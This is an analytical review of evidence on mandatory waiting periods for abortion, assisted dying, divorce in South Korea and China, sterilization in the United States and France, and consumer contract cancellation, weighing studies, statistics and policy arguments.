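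Under Utah's 72-hour waiting period, women waited eight days on average. Among those who waited longer than the law required, nearly half cited a lack of appointments, and 6 percent said they had wanted more time to think. Lengthening the wait by itself seems to have had a modest effect on how many women returned for an abortion. George Washington University's *New in Women's Health Issues* (2016) describes a study by Jessica Sanders and colleagues in which 80 percent returned when Utah required 24 hours and 77 percent when it required 72. Both rules required in-person counseling, so the comparison isolates the added time better than most, although other things could have changed between the two years.

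The Utah interviews and Myers's figures seem to disagree. In Utah, doubt at the first visit predicted which women would still be pregnant, but poverty did not after the analysis accounted for doubt. In the state records, distance and poverty mattered a great deal. One likely explanation is that the Utah researchers met only women who had reached a first appointment, and then lost touch with more than a third of them. Women who could not arrange one of the two trips appear in the birth records but not in the interviews. The number of women in the Utah study who passed the clinic's limit, which was one, is therefore not a measure of how many the law blocked.

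Some women avoided the extra visit by traveling farther. *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access*, an interview study, describes a woman who drove five hours from Idaho to Salt Lake City instead of going to a clinic two hours away, because Utah by then let her attend the information visit by video. Another woman, pregnant after a rape, went to Nevada because a clinic there could see her within 48 hours, while the first appointment in Utah was weeks away.

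### The dispute over abortion waits

Supporters can favor a waiting period without believing that most women are unsure. Utah's governor said that the 72-hour rule would give a woman time "to fully weigh her options", and Oklahoma's said that women need information before a decision they cannot take back. Steve Eliason, who sponsored Utah's rule in the legislature, responded to the follow-up study in KQED's *Study*: "Even if it’s effective for a handful of people, what’s the rush?" Secular Pro-Life's *Utah’s 72-hour waiting period prevents abortions* highlights a woman who canceled two days after her information visit, after a 24-hour wait would have ended.

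People who believe that abortion kills a child can consistently hold that preventing each abortion justifies a great deal of inconvenience to others. But by that reasoning, a birth is a gain even if the mother still wanted an abortion and could not reach the clinic. The argument therefore supports restricting abortion, but it cannot show that waiting helps women reflect.

Critics reply that women have usually thought the decision through before they call a clinic. The federal judge who blocked Tennessee's rule in October 2020 called the idea that women must cool off "highly insulting and paternalistic", and noted that no such wait applies to men. According to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tennessee’s Mandatory Waiting Period for Abortion*, the court found that the wait severely burdened most women and served no legitimate purpose. Tennessee could enforce the rule again from April 2021.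 Roberts and colleagues add that clinics already encourage conflicted women to take more time, so a wait for everyone is unnecessary.

Several governments have since dropped their waits. France abolished its seven-day reflection period in 2016, Virginia repealed its 24-hour wait in 2020, and in 2023 the Netherlands ended its five-day wait and Spain its three-day wait. A Michigan court struck down that state's 24-hour wait in 2025. But Florida began enforcing a 24-hour, two-visit rule in 2022. Tennessee and other states have banned nearly all abortions since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right in 2022, so waiting periods there now make little practical difference.

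### Assisted dying

When Canada legalized assisted dying in 2016, it required ten clear days between the written request and the death. Doctors could shorten this wait if the patient was about to die or lose the capacity to consent. In March 2021 Parliament removed this wait for patients whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable, and required at least 90 days to assess everyone else. Health Canada's annual reports give the outcomes of requests before and after the change.

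| Year | Requests | Died of another cause first | Withdrew the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7,336 | 15.2% | 3.6% |
| 2020 | 9,375 | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| 2021 | 12,286 | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 16,104 | 13.3% | 1.9% |
| 2023 | 19,660 | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 22,535 | 17.8% | 3.1% |

Under the ten-day rule, four to five times as many people died before receiving assistance as withdrew their requests. The wait was probably not why most people who died first went without assistance, because their share did not fall after Parliament removed the wait. Some people ask very late, and others want approval in reserve and never use it.

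Withdrawals also continued. Their share was already falling before 2021 and had recovered by 2024, which suggests that people who have doubts often take time even when no law requires it. These are national totals with no comparison group, and Health Canada changed its reporting rules in 2023, so small differences between years mean little. The figures also cannot show whether a patient who had an assisted death on the third day would have withdrawn on the ninth.

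A safeguard that requires final consent can lead patients who fear losing capacity to die earlier than they want. Canadian law originally required patients to confirm their consent immediately before the procedure. Audrey Parker, a Halifax woman with cancer, chose to die in November 2018, earlier than she wanted, because she feared she would soon be unable to confirm. The 2021 law lets approved patients at risk of losing capacity agree in advance to go ahead on a set date.

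California originally required 15 days between a patient's two spoken requests for lethal medication, and cut this to 48 hours in January 2022. Patients must have a prognosis of six months or less, so the original wait took up at least 8 percent of their expected remaining time. Supporters of the cut cited a figure from the health system Kaiser Permanente that about a fifth of patients died during the wait.

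State reports show that 677 people received prescriptions in 2020, 772 in 2021, 1,270 in 2022 and 1,281 in 2023. The single large increase came in the year the law shortened the wait, which suggests that the longer wait had been stopping several hundred people a year. The same law also required doctors who refuse to take part to say so and transfer the patient's records, which may account for some of the increase.

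The state counts prescriptions rather than requests, so its reports don't show how many patients withdrew or lost capacity during either wait. Patients have to take the drug themselves, so whether they used it is an indirect check. Deaths from the medication rose from 486 in 2021 to 853 in 2022, slightly faster than prescriptions. If the shorter wait had mainly let in people who were acting hastily, more of them might have left the drug unused.

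### Divorce in South Korea

South Korean couples who agreed to divorce could once do so within hours of filing. Starting in 2005, individual courts imposed waits, usually of one to three weeks. In June 2008 a national law set the wait at three months for parents of minor children and one month for other couples. *Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee, 2010) used the staggered introduction of waits across 54 courts to compare how many couples filed with how many divorced.

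Divorces fell by about 5 percent, while filings did not change significantly. Lee reasons that if the wait were mainly a burden, couples would foresee it and fewer would file. The results fit better with couples who file in anger and then calm down, or who learn something new about their marriage. To distinguish between these two explanations, Lee compared the effect by month. It was largest in August and September and absent in winter, which Lee attributes to summer heat making people irritable. The test is ingenious but weak because it relies on twelve imprecise monthly estimates.

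A waiting period can obstruct divorce even if filings hold steady. Both spouses must appear in court after filing to confirm the divorce, so one who has second thoughts can stop it for both. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee 2013), the published version, reports the same contrast between filings and divorces, though its title no longer mentions projection bias.

Much of the initial fall was temporary. In the working paper, divorces dropped by about 11 percent in the month a court adopted a wait, by 4 percent over the next six months, and by 3 percent after that. Some of the first month's drop must be postponement. Postponement also affects Lee's estimate that the national law cut divorces by about 20 percent, because the data end in December 2008 and parents who filed when the law began in late June could not divorce before late September.

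*Between Calm and Passion* (Wie and Kim, 2015) estimates a larger and lasting fall in divorces of about 9 percent. It also finds that more couples canceled their filings, and that the wait did not affect couples who had already separated or had conclusive grounds for divorce. This is the clearest sign of reconsideration in any of the three fields, because a wait that worked by obstruction should also have stopped some of the separated couples. The findings don't show that the couples who canceled were later glad they had.

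### Divorce in China

China's cooling-off rule, in force since January 2021, applies to couples who register a divorce by agreement. Either spouse can withdraw the application during the first 30 days. After that, the application lapses unless both spouses request the certificate in person, according to Yicai Global's *Divorce Rate Halves After China Brings In Cooling-Off Period*. The law therefore requires a second visit as well as a wait, and lets either spouse stop the process.

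China registered 296,000 divorces in the first quarter of 2021, down 72 percent from the previous quarter, according to Sixth Tone's *Cool Off Period Greatly Lowers Divorce Rate, China Says* (2021). The earlier figure was inflated by couples rushing to divorce before the cooling-off rule took effect, as The New York Times (2021) reported, and the later one was reduced because any couple who applied in January had to wait until February. Caixin's *Divorces Fall by Half in China After ‘Cooling Off’ Rule Takes Effect* (2021) gives a fall of 52 percent from the first quarter of 2020, but the pandemic had already reduced divorces in that quarter. There were more than a million in the first quarter of 2019.

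*The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* (Zheng, Niu and Chen, 2024) attributes an annual reduction of 2.6 million divorces to the rule. That figure cannot describe what happened, because registered divorces fell by only about 1.9 million, from a peak of 4 million in 2019 to a low of 2.1 million in 2022. The national model fits seven coefficients to seven years of data, so no data are left to test it. The paper's pooled provincial estimate, multiplied by 31 provinces, implies a reduction of about 1.3 million. Neither estimate has a comparison group, because the rule began everywhere at once.

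Most of the fall has lasted, although divorces have been rising again since the 2022 low.

China had 2.62 million registered divorces in 2024 (Cheng, 2025, *China records 6.1m marriage registrations in 2024*) and 2.743 million in 2025 (CGTN, 2026), so about a third of the fall between 2019 and 2022 had been reversed by 2025. Registered divorces rose from 1.331 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.383 million in the first half of 2026 (Global Times, 2026, *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year*). The figure for the first half of 2021 was 966,000.

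The 30-day rule does not explain all of the remaining fall in divorce registrations. Annual marriages fell from 13.5 million in 2013 to 6.1 million in 2024, so there were fewer recent marriages that could end in divorce. Some couples also went to court instead, where the rule does not apply. Yicai Global (2025) reports about 3.5 million divorces in total for 2024, which implies that nearly 900,000 went through the courts, compared with about 650,000 in 2019. That increase offsets roughly a sixth of the fall in registrations.

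The most serious objection to the Chinese rule is that it can trap victims of domestic violence. An abusive husband who has agreed to a divorce can withdraw his agreement or not turn up, and his wife then has to sue. The sociologist Ethan Michelson has found that Chinese courts usually refuse a first petition, even when the wife alleges violence. In South Korea, by contrast, judges can shorten or waive the wait when there is domestic violence. The Chinese figures don't show how many of the missing divorces were still wanted by a victim.

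China's 30-day divorce cooling-off period may also discourage some women from marrying. In *Gendered reacculturation and marriage negotiation among single Chinese female returnees*, one woman complained that a husband could block a divorce during this period and that her city offered few appointments for divorce but unlimited ones for marriage.

### Extra visits, prior certainty and the cost of time

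The length of a waiting period is a poor guide to its effect. A 24-hour abortion wait with a phone call had little lasting effect, while a wait of similar length with a second visit kept about one woman in eleven from having an abortion. When a law requires a return visit, work schedules, transport or a reluctant spouse can affect the outcome, whether or not the person has reconsidered. If lawmakers want people to confirm a decision, letting them do so remotely would keep the time for reflection and remove much of the obstruction.

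People who are already certain are less likely to respond to the wait itself. Korean couples who had already separated went ahead with divorce regardless, and few Utah women who felt little conflict about having an abortion became less sure. This supports aiming waits at people in doubt, but such a rule is hard to write into law because anyone who learns that doubt brings a delay has a reason to hide it. Facts that are difficult to fake, such as a year of living apart, are better grounds for exemption than a declaration of certainty.

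The harm done by each day of waiting depends on how quickly the act loses value. Abortion becomes more expensive and riskier by the week, and a dying patient may have only days left. Delaying a divorce by a month usually does little harm unless one spouse is in danger, but very long waits are harmful. Wong (2021), in *Can’t Wait Any Longer?*, studied American states that shortened their waiting periods for divorce and found that cutting them to a year and a half or less increased remarriage among older people. Remarriage can be an important way for an older woman to recover if divorce has left her poor, and a law that preserves a few other marriages may deny her that chance.

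## Sterilization: patient records and follow-up studies

The American 30-day wait for federally funded sterilization began as a protection against coercion. Its defenders now also present it as a protection against regret, and several studies have measured how common regret is. Other studies use hospital records to count the women who asked for the operation and went home without it.

### How common regret is

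The longest follow-up comes from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization (CREST), which enrolled 11,232 women aged 18 to 44 who had tubal operations between 1978 and 1987. *Poststerilization regret* (1999) estimates that the probability of expressing regret in a follow-up interview within 14 years was 20.3 percent for women who had the operation at 30 or younger and 5.9 percent for those who had it after 30. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 articles, found that women who had the operation at 30 or younger were about twice as likely to regret it as those who had it later, and about eight times as likely to seek a reversal or in vitro fertilization.

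The CREST figures give little support for the idea that childbirth is a hot state of the kind a waiting period should guard against. Among the younger women, regret was about as common after an operation within a year of the last birth (22.3 percent) as after one at delivery (20.3 percent after a cesarean, 23.7 percent after a vaginal birth). It was 11.3 percent when the youngest child was four to seven years old and 8.3 percent when the child was older. Women with older children differ in other ways, so time alone may not explain the decline. If time does reduce regret, it seems to take years, so a 30-day wait would do little.

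Some regret also has more to do with the marriage than with the operation. The Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, summarized the five-year results for 3,672 of the CREST women. About 7 percent regretted their own operation, and 6 percent of a comparison group of wives regretted their husbands' vasectomies. Women who had serious conflict in their relationship before the operation were more likely to regret tubal sterilization.

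Newer American estimates come from the National Survey of Family Growth, a federal survey of people of reproductive age. *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age* (Danvers and Evans, 2022) counted a woman as regretful if she had undergone a reversal or "definitely" wanted one. *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023* (Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues, 2026) also counted women who "probably" wanted one. In Canada, Rodowa, Waddington and Pudwell asked directly about regret in an online survey, summarized by the gynecologist Rebecca Allen.

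| Study | Women | Measure of regret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | 11,232, sterilized 1978–1987 | Expressed regret in a follow-up interview within 14 years | 20.3% if sterilized at 30 or younger, 5.9% if older |
| Danvers and Evans | 1,549, surveyed 2015–2019 | Had a reversal or definitely wants one | 12.6% if sterilized at 21–30, 6.7% if older |
| Chiang and colleagues | Survey samples from 2006 to 2023 | Definitely or probably wants a reversal | 26.8% in 2006–2010, 21.3% in 2022–2023 |
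| Canadian survey (Allen) | 844, recruited on social media in 2021 | Agrees with "I regret the choice that was made" | 15.9% |

The measured rate of regret depends heavily on how regret is defined. Danvers and Evans found a rate of 10.2 percent overall, while Chiang and colleagues found 24.6 percent across all years from the same survey program, or 13.5 percent counting only women who "definitely" wanted a reversal. Chiang and colleagues also excluded women who answered "don't know" or whose answers were missing, who made up more than a quarter of the women with tubal sterilizations, partly because of a programming error in the survey. Wanting a reversal is an imperfect measure of regret, since a woman who has remarried may want another child and still think the operation was right at the time.

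*Age and Risk of Sterilization Regret* (2022), a commentary on Danvers and Evans's study, remarks that regret now falls as women get older, whereas in CREST it rose with time. Part of that contrast arises because CREST reported a cumulative probability, while the newer survey records how each woman feels on the day of the interview. A cumulative probability cannot fall, because a woman who once expressed regret stays in the count even if she later changes her mind.

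The findings also differ for women without children. In CREST, they had the lowest rate of regret of any group of younger women, at 6.3 percent, but Chiang and colleagues found that they were far more likely than mothers to want a reversal. Fewer than 1 percent of the women in the newer analysis were childless, however, so that result is based on very few people.

### Whether the wait reduces regret

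No study appears to compare regret among women who had to wait 30 days with regret among similar women who did not. Rowlands and Thomas, in *Mandatory Waiting Periods before Abortion and Sterilization*, found very little research even on the harm that waiting does to sterilization patients. CREST does not allow a before-and-after comparison because it enrolled its first patients in the year the government issued the rule.

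*Desire for Sterilization Reversal* (2025) comes closest to testing whether the wait prevents regret. It used survey answers from 469 women who had had a tubal ligation in the previous five years. Those who had used Medicaid or paid nothing had 1.92 times the odds of wanting a reversal, after adjustment for social and demographic differences. The confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 3.91, so the data are compatible with no difference or a large one. If the wait prevented most regret, one would expect lower odds among the women it applied to. But poorer women may face pressures that the survey did not record, and might have had even more regret without the wait.

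Chiang and colleagues found almost no difference by insurance after adjustment (odds ratio 1.06 for 2006–2019). They knew only each woman's insurance at the time of the survey, which could be many years after the operation.

Operations postponed during the pandemic provide some evidence about the effects of a much longer delay. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* describes 45 women who could not get the operation they had requested. Of the 35 whom the researchers could follow for 18 months, 12 had since had the operation, 17 (nearly half) were still waiting for it and 6 no longer wanted it. About one in six had therefore changed her mind, though over a period 18 times as long as the federal wait. The sample is tiny, and some of the six might have been content with the operation if they had had it on time.

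Patients are divided over the wait. In interviews by Hartheimer and colleagues, which the medical writer Melinda Young reported in 2025, a 40-year-old patient called it "a good safety measure" and changed her mind about the operation. A 27-year-old still wanted the operation and had no appointment. Some patients had signed the form without realizing there was a waiting period, and others thought the 30 days were a deadline for having the surgery or the time Medicaid needed to process an application. Patients who don't know the wait is meant for reconsidering are unlikely to use it that way.

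In another set of interviews, many women could name a possible benefit of the wait, but those who had gone through it said it had not helped them. Women on Medicaid and women with private insurance described making the decision in much the same way.

A clearer consent form might do more than a longer wait. Borrero, Zite and colleagues (2014), in *Medicaid Policy on Sterilization*, cite a study in which 34 percent of women who had just reviewed the federal consent form gave a wrong answer about whether sterilization is permanent. In a randomized trial with 200 women on Medicaid, a simplified form raised the share who knew that sterilization is permanent by 16 percentage points and the share who knew about the 30-day wait by 24 points. The trial measured understanding, which is the form's purpose, rather than later regret.

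### Requests that go unfulfilled

More than 70 percent of American women who have a sterilization within two years of giving birth have it right after the delivery, when they are already in the hospital, according to Borrero and colleagues. A woman who misses that chance has to arrange a separate operation while caring for a newborn.

The best recent figures come from *Medicaid and Fulfillment of Postpartum Permanent Contraception Requests* (2023), which examined the records of 43,915 patients at four hospitals in Ohio, Illinois, Alabama and California. Of these patients, 3,013 had a documented plan for sterilization and either Medicaid or private insurance. In this group, 52.8 percent of the Medicaid patients had the operation before leaving the hospital, compared with 70.8 percent of the privately insured. After adjustment for age, prenatal care, type of delivery and other differences,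 the privately insured had 1.48 times the odds of getting it. The ratio was 1.36 a year after delivery, so most of the disadvantage remained.

Results elsewhere vary widely. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* cites a Chicago study of 231 patients with a documented plan, 51.1 percent of whom had the operation immediately after giving birth. Byrne, Smith and colleagues, in *Accessibility to postpartum tubal ligation after a vaginal delivery*, studied requests from 2015 to 2019 at a hospital where the Medicaid rule was not a limiting factor. Nearly 90 percent of the women got the operation, though that hospital may be unusually good at providing it. Allen (2013), in *Postpartum Tubal Sterilization*, summarizes research that found large differences between hospitals and between states that insurance, type of delivery and demographics did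 not explain.

Researchers often name the lack of a valid Medicaid form as the most common reason for failure, but it cannot be the only one. In the four hospitals, 42.2 percent of the 980 Medicaid patients who went without the operation had a valid form at delivery. Earlier records show 48.1 percent of 555 such patients with one. Operating rooms were full, or doctors advised against surgery because of anemia or obesity, or the patient asked to put it off. (A form can also be valid and sitting in a clinic across town when the patient goes into labor.)

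The other 57.8 percent of the 980, about 566 women, make up 27 percent of all Medicaid requests in the four hospitals. The form and the wait could have blocked at most roughly that share before discharge, not counting cases where a valid form went missing on the day. The true share is probably lower, because some of these women may have decided against the operation and never signed, and others would have missed it anyway because the operating room was full. Privately insured patients needed no federal form, and 29.2 percent of them still went home without the operation.

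It is also uncertain how much of the gap between the two groups is due to the wait. *Association between neighborhood disadvantage and fulfillment of desired postpartum sterilization* reports that in earlier work the gap was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for patient and physician factors, and suggests that Medicaid may be a proxy for factors such as poor prenatal care. However, adjusting for prenatal care can hide part of the rule's effect. As *Neighbourhood socioeconomic position, prenatal care and fulfilment of postpartum permanent contraception* explains, a Medicaid patient has to sign the consent form during prenatal care, at least 30 days ahead. A privately insured woman who first sees a doctor at 37 weeks can still have the operation at delivery, but the rule usually prevents this for a woman on Medicaid.

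Hospital records can also miss women who wanted the operation but never filled out a form. *Improving assessment of demand for postpartum tubal ligation* (Potter, Burke and colleagues, 2021) concluded from research in Texas that counts based on forms and clinical records probably understate demand.

Estimates of how many women become pregnant after not getting a sterilization they requested differ even more. In a Texas study by Thurman and Janecek, which Borrero and colleagues cite, 47 percent of women who requested a postpartum sterilization and did not get it were pregnant within a year, more than twice the rate among women who had not asked for one. In the records of the 555 Medicaid patients, the figure was 23.8 percent, compared with 9.3 percent of 54 privately insured women. In a study of high-risk patients, 17 percent became pregnant over 27 months.

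Women who expect to be sterilized may not have a backup method of contraception. In *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests*, 48 percent of the 91 women who requested sterilization but did not receive it left the hospital with some form of contraception, compared with 74 percent of women who had never requested it. By the end of the study, the figures had risen to 81 and 90 percent. Offering an effective temporary method before discharge would therefore prevent some pregnancies, whether or not the waiting period changes.

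### Where the national figures come from

Arguments against the wait often cite 62,000 unfulfilled sterilization requests, 10,000 abortions and 19,000 unintended births a year. These figures are estimates from a cost model rather than counts. Borrero and four co-authors published the model in 2013 in *Potential unintended pregnancies averted and cost savings associated with a revised Medicaid sterilization policy*.

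The model is based on an estimated 255,000 requests a year for federally funded sterilization after childbirth. According to its abstract, quoted by the demographer John Weeks (2013), an estimated 53.3 percent of women get the operation now and 77.5 percent would under a revised policy. The difference of 24.2 percentage points amounts to about 62,000 women a year. The model projects about 29,000 pregnancies among them in the following year, or 47 percent, the rate Thurman and Janecek found. About a third of the pregnancies would end in abortion and the rest in birth, at a public cost of $215 million, or about $7,400 per pregnancy.

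Papers that cite the model sometimes misstate it. *Permanent Contraception and the Federal Consent Process* (Cox Bauer, Anschutz and colleagues, 2024) gives 62,000 as the number of unfulfilled requests a year. In the model, the Medicaid policy blocks 62,000 requests, out of a total of about 120,000 that go unfulfilled. *Contraception Use in Patients With Unfulfilled Permanent Postpartum Contraception Requests* puts the national total at over 350,000 a year across all kinds of insurance and says that 30 to 50 percent of requests fail. Those figures would require at least 700,000 requests a year, or about one for every five American births, whereas about 7 percent of patients in the four hospitals made a request.

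The 7 percent figure also allows a rough check on the model's 255,000. The United States had about 4 million births a year when the model appeared, which would mean about 275,000 requests in total. If 69 percent of those came from Medicaid patients, as in the four hospitals, there would be about 190,000 Medicaid requests, a quarter fewer than in the model. But four hospitals do not represent the country, and if Potter and colleagues are right that records understate demand, the model's figure is reasonable.

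The 47 percent pregnancy rate is harder to defend. It comes from one Texas study, and HCPLive's report on it describes women without adequate insurance. A state program covered undocumented immigrants' medical care around delivery but did not pay for tubal ligation. These women probably also had trouble getting other contraception afterwards, so the figure may overstate the pregnancy rate among Medicaid patients in general.

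The model also makes the large assumption that reform would raise the success rate by 24 percentage points. If Medicaid patients only caught up with private patients in the four hospitals, the gain would be 18 points. If the gain matched the adjusted gap, it would be about 9.5 points, since multiplying the odds by 1.48 would raise a 52.8 percent rate to about 62 percent. The table keeps the model's 255,000 requests and varies the other two assumptions.

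| Gain from reform | Additional operations | Pregnancies avoided at a 47% rate | Pregnancies avoided at a 24% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.2 points (the model) | 62,000 | 29,000 | 15,000 |
| 18 points (gap with private patients) | 46,000 | 22,000 | 11,000 |
| 9.5 points (adjusted gap) | 24,000 | 11,000 | 6,000 |

The lowest figure is probably too low, because the adjustment removes some of the rule's effect along with the differences in prenatal care. Byrne and colleagues' result also suggests that a determined hospital can exceed the private patients' 71 percent. Still, 29,000 is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. Even the lowest estimate means thousands of unwanted pregnancies a year, a serious harm from a rule with no demonstrated effect on regret.

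Some of the conditions behind the model have changed since 2013. Medicaid coverage for pregnancy usually ended soon after delivery then, but Cox Bauer and colleagues report that 47 states had extended it to a year by May 2024, which gives women more time to return for sterilization. Many states have banned most abortions since 2022, so more of the pregnancies in the model would now end in birth.

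The model does not count any benefit from preventing regret. If the rule blocks 62,000 operations a year regardless of how certain the women are, and 10 to 20 percent of them would have regretted the operation, it spares 6,000 to 12,000 women that regret and denies 50,000 or more an operation they would have been content with. Delay looks better if it mainly stops hesitant women, as seems to have happened with divorce in South Korea. But missing forms and late prenatal visits have no obvious connection with doubt. However, the calculation leaves out women who reconsider early and never ask again at delivery, since they may not appear in the records as unfulfilled requests.

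### The dispute over reform

Critics object first that the rule treats women unequally. The Hastings Center's *Requests for Sterilization Abortion Bans and Reproductive Justice* argues that it implies women on Medicaid need a mandatory wait to think while women with private insurance do not. Nearly half of the women Medicaid insures are Black or Hispanic, so a rule the government adopted largely to protect them now delays them disproportionately. Cox Bauer and colleagues want to abolish the wait. They are right that no evidence supports 30 days in particular, but they put regret at 2 to 3 percent, well below every estimate in the table above.

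The argument for keeping a safeguard rests on abuses more recent than the rule. Borrero and colleagues, who want the wait greatly shortened or abolished, acknowledge allegations that nearly 150 women in California prisons were coercively sterilized between 2006 and 2010. The National Women's Law Center's *The Politics of Hysterectomy* reports that 31 states and the District of Columbia still allow some sterilizations without the person's consent, through laws that give judges wide discretion over who can consent.

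The prison cases can support either side. California's state auditor later found missing signatures and apparent breaches of the waiting period in some of them, so the legal requirement did not stop doctors who were willing to ignore it. But the auditor could check the dates on the forms. An abusive doctor can more easily claim to have had a good conversation with the patient than explain away a signature dated the day before surgery.

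Rowlands and Thomas favor replacing legislation with professional guidelines, which would let clinicians give more time to patients who need it, such as those in conflict with a partner. That would suit most patients well. The weakness of the proposal is that guidelines leave the decision with clinicians, and the federal rule exists because some clinicians pressured patients to be sterilized.

The most detailed reform plan would keep a waiting period but cut it from 30 days to 72 hours. The Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access (CECA) sent the plan, *Updated recommendations for updating the federal sterilization consent policy and process* (2023), to the federal Office of Population Affairs in August 2023 after consulting 19 experts from 16 organizations, a disability coalition, and two panels with 16 community members. The plan would also keep the consent form valid for a year instead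 of 180 days, lower the minimum age from 21 to 18, let people sign while seeking or having an abortion, and recognize agreements under which a disabled person makes the decision with help from someone they trust.

That would restore the 72-hour wait that the government abandoned in 1978, so patients' protection would depend heavily on the ban on taking consent during labor. CECA does not formally propose lifting that ban, although it says in its letter that people can consent at the time of birth with appropriate counseling. If the ban were also lifted, a 72-hour wait would offer little protection against pressure in the maternity ward.

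CECA would replace the longer wait mostly with oversight. It asks the government to survey patients about coercion, collect their experiences during the wait or after the operation, and keep a database of providers reported for misconduct, with a process for investigating them. Some of those it consulted feared that changing the form and the wait without wider reforms could increase coercion. Monitoring could catch a clinic that pressures its patients, which a waiting period alone cannot do, but it would cost money every year and depend on officials acting on what they find.

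The federal government has so far kept the rule as it is. In June 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services asked to extend approval of the existing consent form for three years, according to the Federal Register's *30 D FRN Sterilzation Consent Form* (2025). The notice estimates that 100,000 people a year fill in the form and that it takes each of them an hour. The department reissued the form in July with an expiry date of July 31, 2028, according to the Louisiana Department of Health's notice to providers, *Updated Sterilization Consent Form* (2025).

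Even a new expiration date on the consent form can affect whether a claim is paid. Louisiana requires the version that is current when the patient consents. Nevada Medicaid's *Federal Consent for Sterilization (Form HHS-687) Updates and Requirements* (2026) says the program will deny claims if the version expired before the date of the operation. Taken literally, that could leave a surgeon unpaid if the form was current when the patient signed it but expired before the operation a few months later.

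States have made smaller changes. California introduced its own consent form in April 2025, and its Medicaid program accepts only that form. The Oklahoma Health Care Authority's *APA WF # 25-22 Elective Sterilization Clarification* (2025) proposed dropping the consent form for non-elective sterilizations so that paperwork would not delay medically necessary care. It would keep the form and the 30-day wait for elective operations, as federal funding requires.

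### France's four-month reflection period

France imposes a much longer wait, and imposes it on everyone. Under a 2001 law, now article L2123-1 of the Public Health Code, an adult who wants a contraceptive sterilization, including a vasectomy, must first see a doctor, who explains the risks and consequences and provides written information. The patient must then wait four months and confirm the decision in writing before the operation. A doctor may refuse to operate but must say so at the first consultation.

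The French rule avoids the main American complaint about equality, because it doesn't depend on who pays. The waiting period also ends more deliberately, with a written confirmation. But no one seems to have compared regret before and after the law, so the French experience can't be used to judge whether a four-month wait works better than a one-month wait or none.

A rule that applies to everyone can still be harder for some people to satisfy. A woman in France who wants to be sterilized during a planned cesarean at 39 weeks has to see the doctor by about the 22nd week of pregnancy, whereas an American on Medicaid can sign as late as the 34th. A woman who starts prenatal care late, or decides in the last months of pregnancy, will miss the French deadline whatever insurance she has.

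## Consumer contracts: seller surveys and market data

Very few American buyers with a three-day right to cancel use it. Unlike sterilization patients on Medicaid, they don't have to do anything more if they still want what they chose.

### What sellers report about the three-day right

For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014), research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses in 2010 that they thought were subject to a three-day cooling-off rule. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, of which 175 were home improvement contractors and 25 were gyms. Of these, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Sovern could not survey pure door-to-door sellers, the original target of the rules, because so few were left.

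| Customers who cancel within three days | Share of businesses giving notice |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Fewer than 1% | 29% |
| 1–2% | 8% |
| "Very few" or similar words | 10% |
| 3–5% | 2% |
| 5–10% | 8% |
| 10% or more | 3% |

These are shares of businesses, so a contractor with twenty customers counts as much as a gym with thousands. An average across businesses can differ greatly from the share of contracts cancelled. In a 1981 survey that Walker Research conducted for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), companies with any cancellations reported an average rate of 6 percent, but customers had cancelled only about 0.3 percent of all the companies' contracts within three days. The 0.3 percent figure is uncertain because a third of the executives did not know or said that distributors handled cancellations.

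Sellers who answer survey questions without pay are probably more conscientious than those who hang up. As Sovern points out, customers of the sellers who hang up may have more reason to cancel. Fourteen of the 200 respondents mentioned high-pressure selling by other businesses, ten of them unprompted.

### Spoken and written notice

All the sellers in the comparison gave written notice of the right to cancel, but 51 never mentioned it in conversation, while 106 did. Among the sellers who never mentioned it, 53 percent said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who did. Only 20 percent of the sellers who never mentioned it had a cancellation rate of at least 1 percent, compared with 43 percent of the others.

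The second comparison depends on how Sovern treated vague answers. Eleven sellers, all of whom told their customers about the right, gave answers such as "very few", which Sovern counted as rates of 1 to 5 percent. If "very few" meant less than 1 percent, the 43 percent falls to about 33 percent, and the difference from sellers who did not tell their customers is no longer statistically significant (p of about 0.08). The difference in the share of sellers with no cancellations does not depend on this choice and is too large to attribute to chance.

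Sellers chose whether to mention the right, so mentioning it may not have caused the extra cancellations. One respondent described mentioning it when a customer was "hemming and hawing", and a hesitant customer is more likely to cancel anyway. Another avoided the subject for fear of prompting a cancellation. Still, telling people about a right plausibly makes them use it more, since many never read the contract. The FTC rule already requires sellers to mention the right aloud, but the three-day right for home loans requires only written notice.

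### What low use means

The simplest explanation for low use is that buyers are satisfied. In another 1981 survey for the FTC, the Public Sector Research Group questioned more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something at home, at work or at a product party in the previous year. None had used the three-day right to cancel. Seventy-eight percent of the buyers were very satisfied, and only seven people said they had become dissatisfied before the product arrived. But 82 percent received their purchase only after the three days had ended, so most could not inspect it while they could still cancel.

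Ignorance of the right to cancel explains less than one might expect. Without prompting, 43 percent of respondents said they could cancel within three days. When the interviewer mentioned the right, another 41 percent said they knew about it, though some may just have been agreeing. Nobody recorded how many of the dissatisfied buyers knew about the right.

Of the 28 buyers the survey classed as dissatisfied, 87 percent did nothing about it. Most said they weren't that dissatisfied, but 19 percent thought acting would be too much trouble, 27 percent thought it would do no good, and 27 percent did not want to offend the salesperson. Each of the last three percentages represents only a handful of answers, but the reluctance to offend suggests that some of the social pressure of a sales visit continues after the visit ends.

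A low cancellation rate could also mean that the right has succeeded in making pressure selling unprofitable. At the FTC's 1971 hearings on its rule, officials from several states with similar laws said that complaints had fallen sharply. But a Michigan official reported that of 68 people who had complained to the state's consumer council about door-to-door sales, only seven had tried to cancel within three business days.

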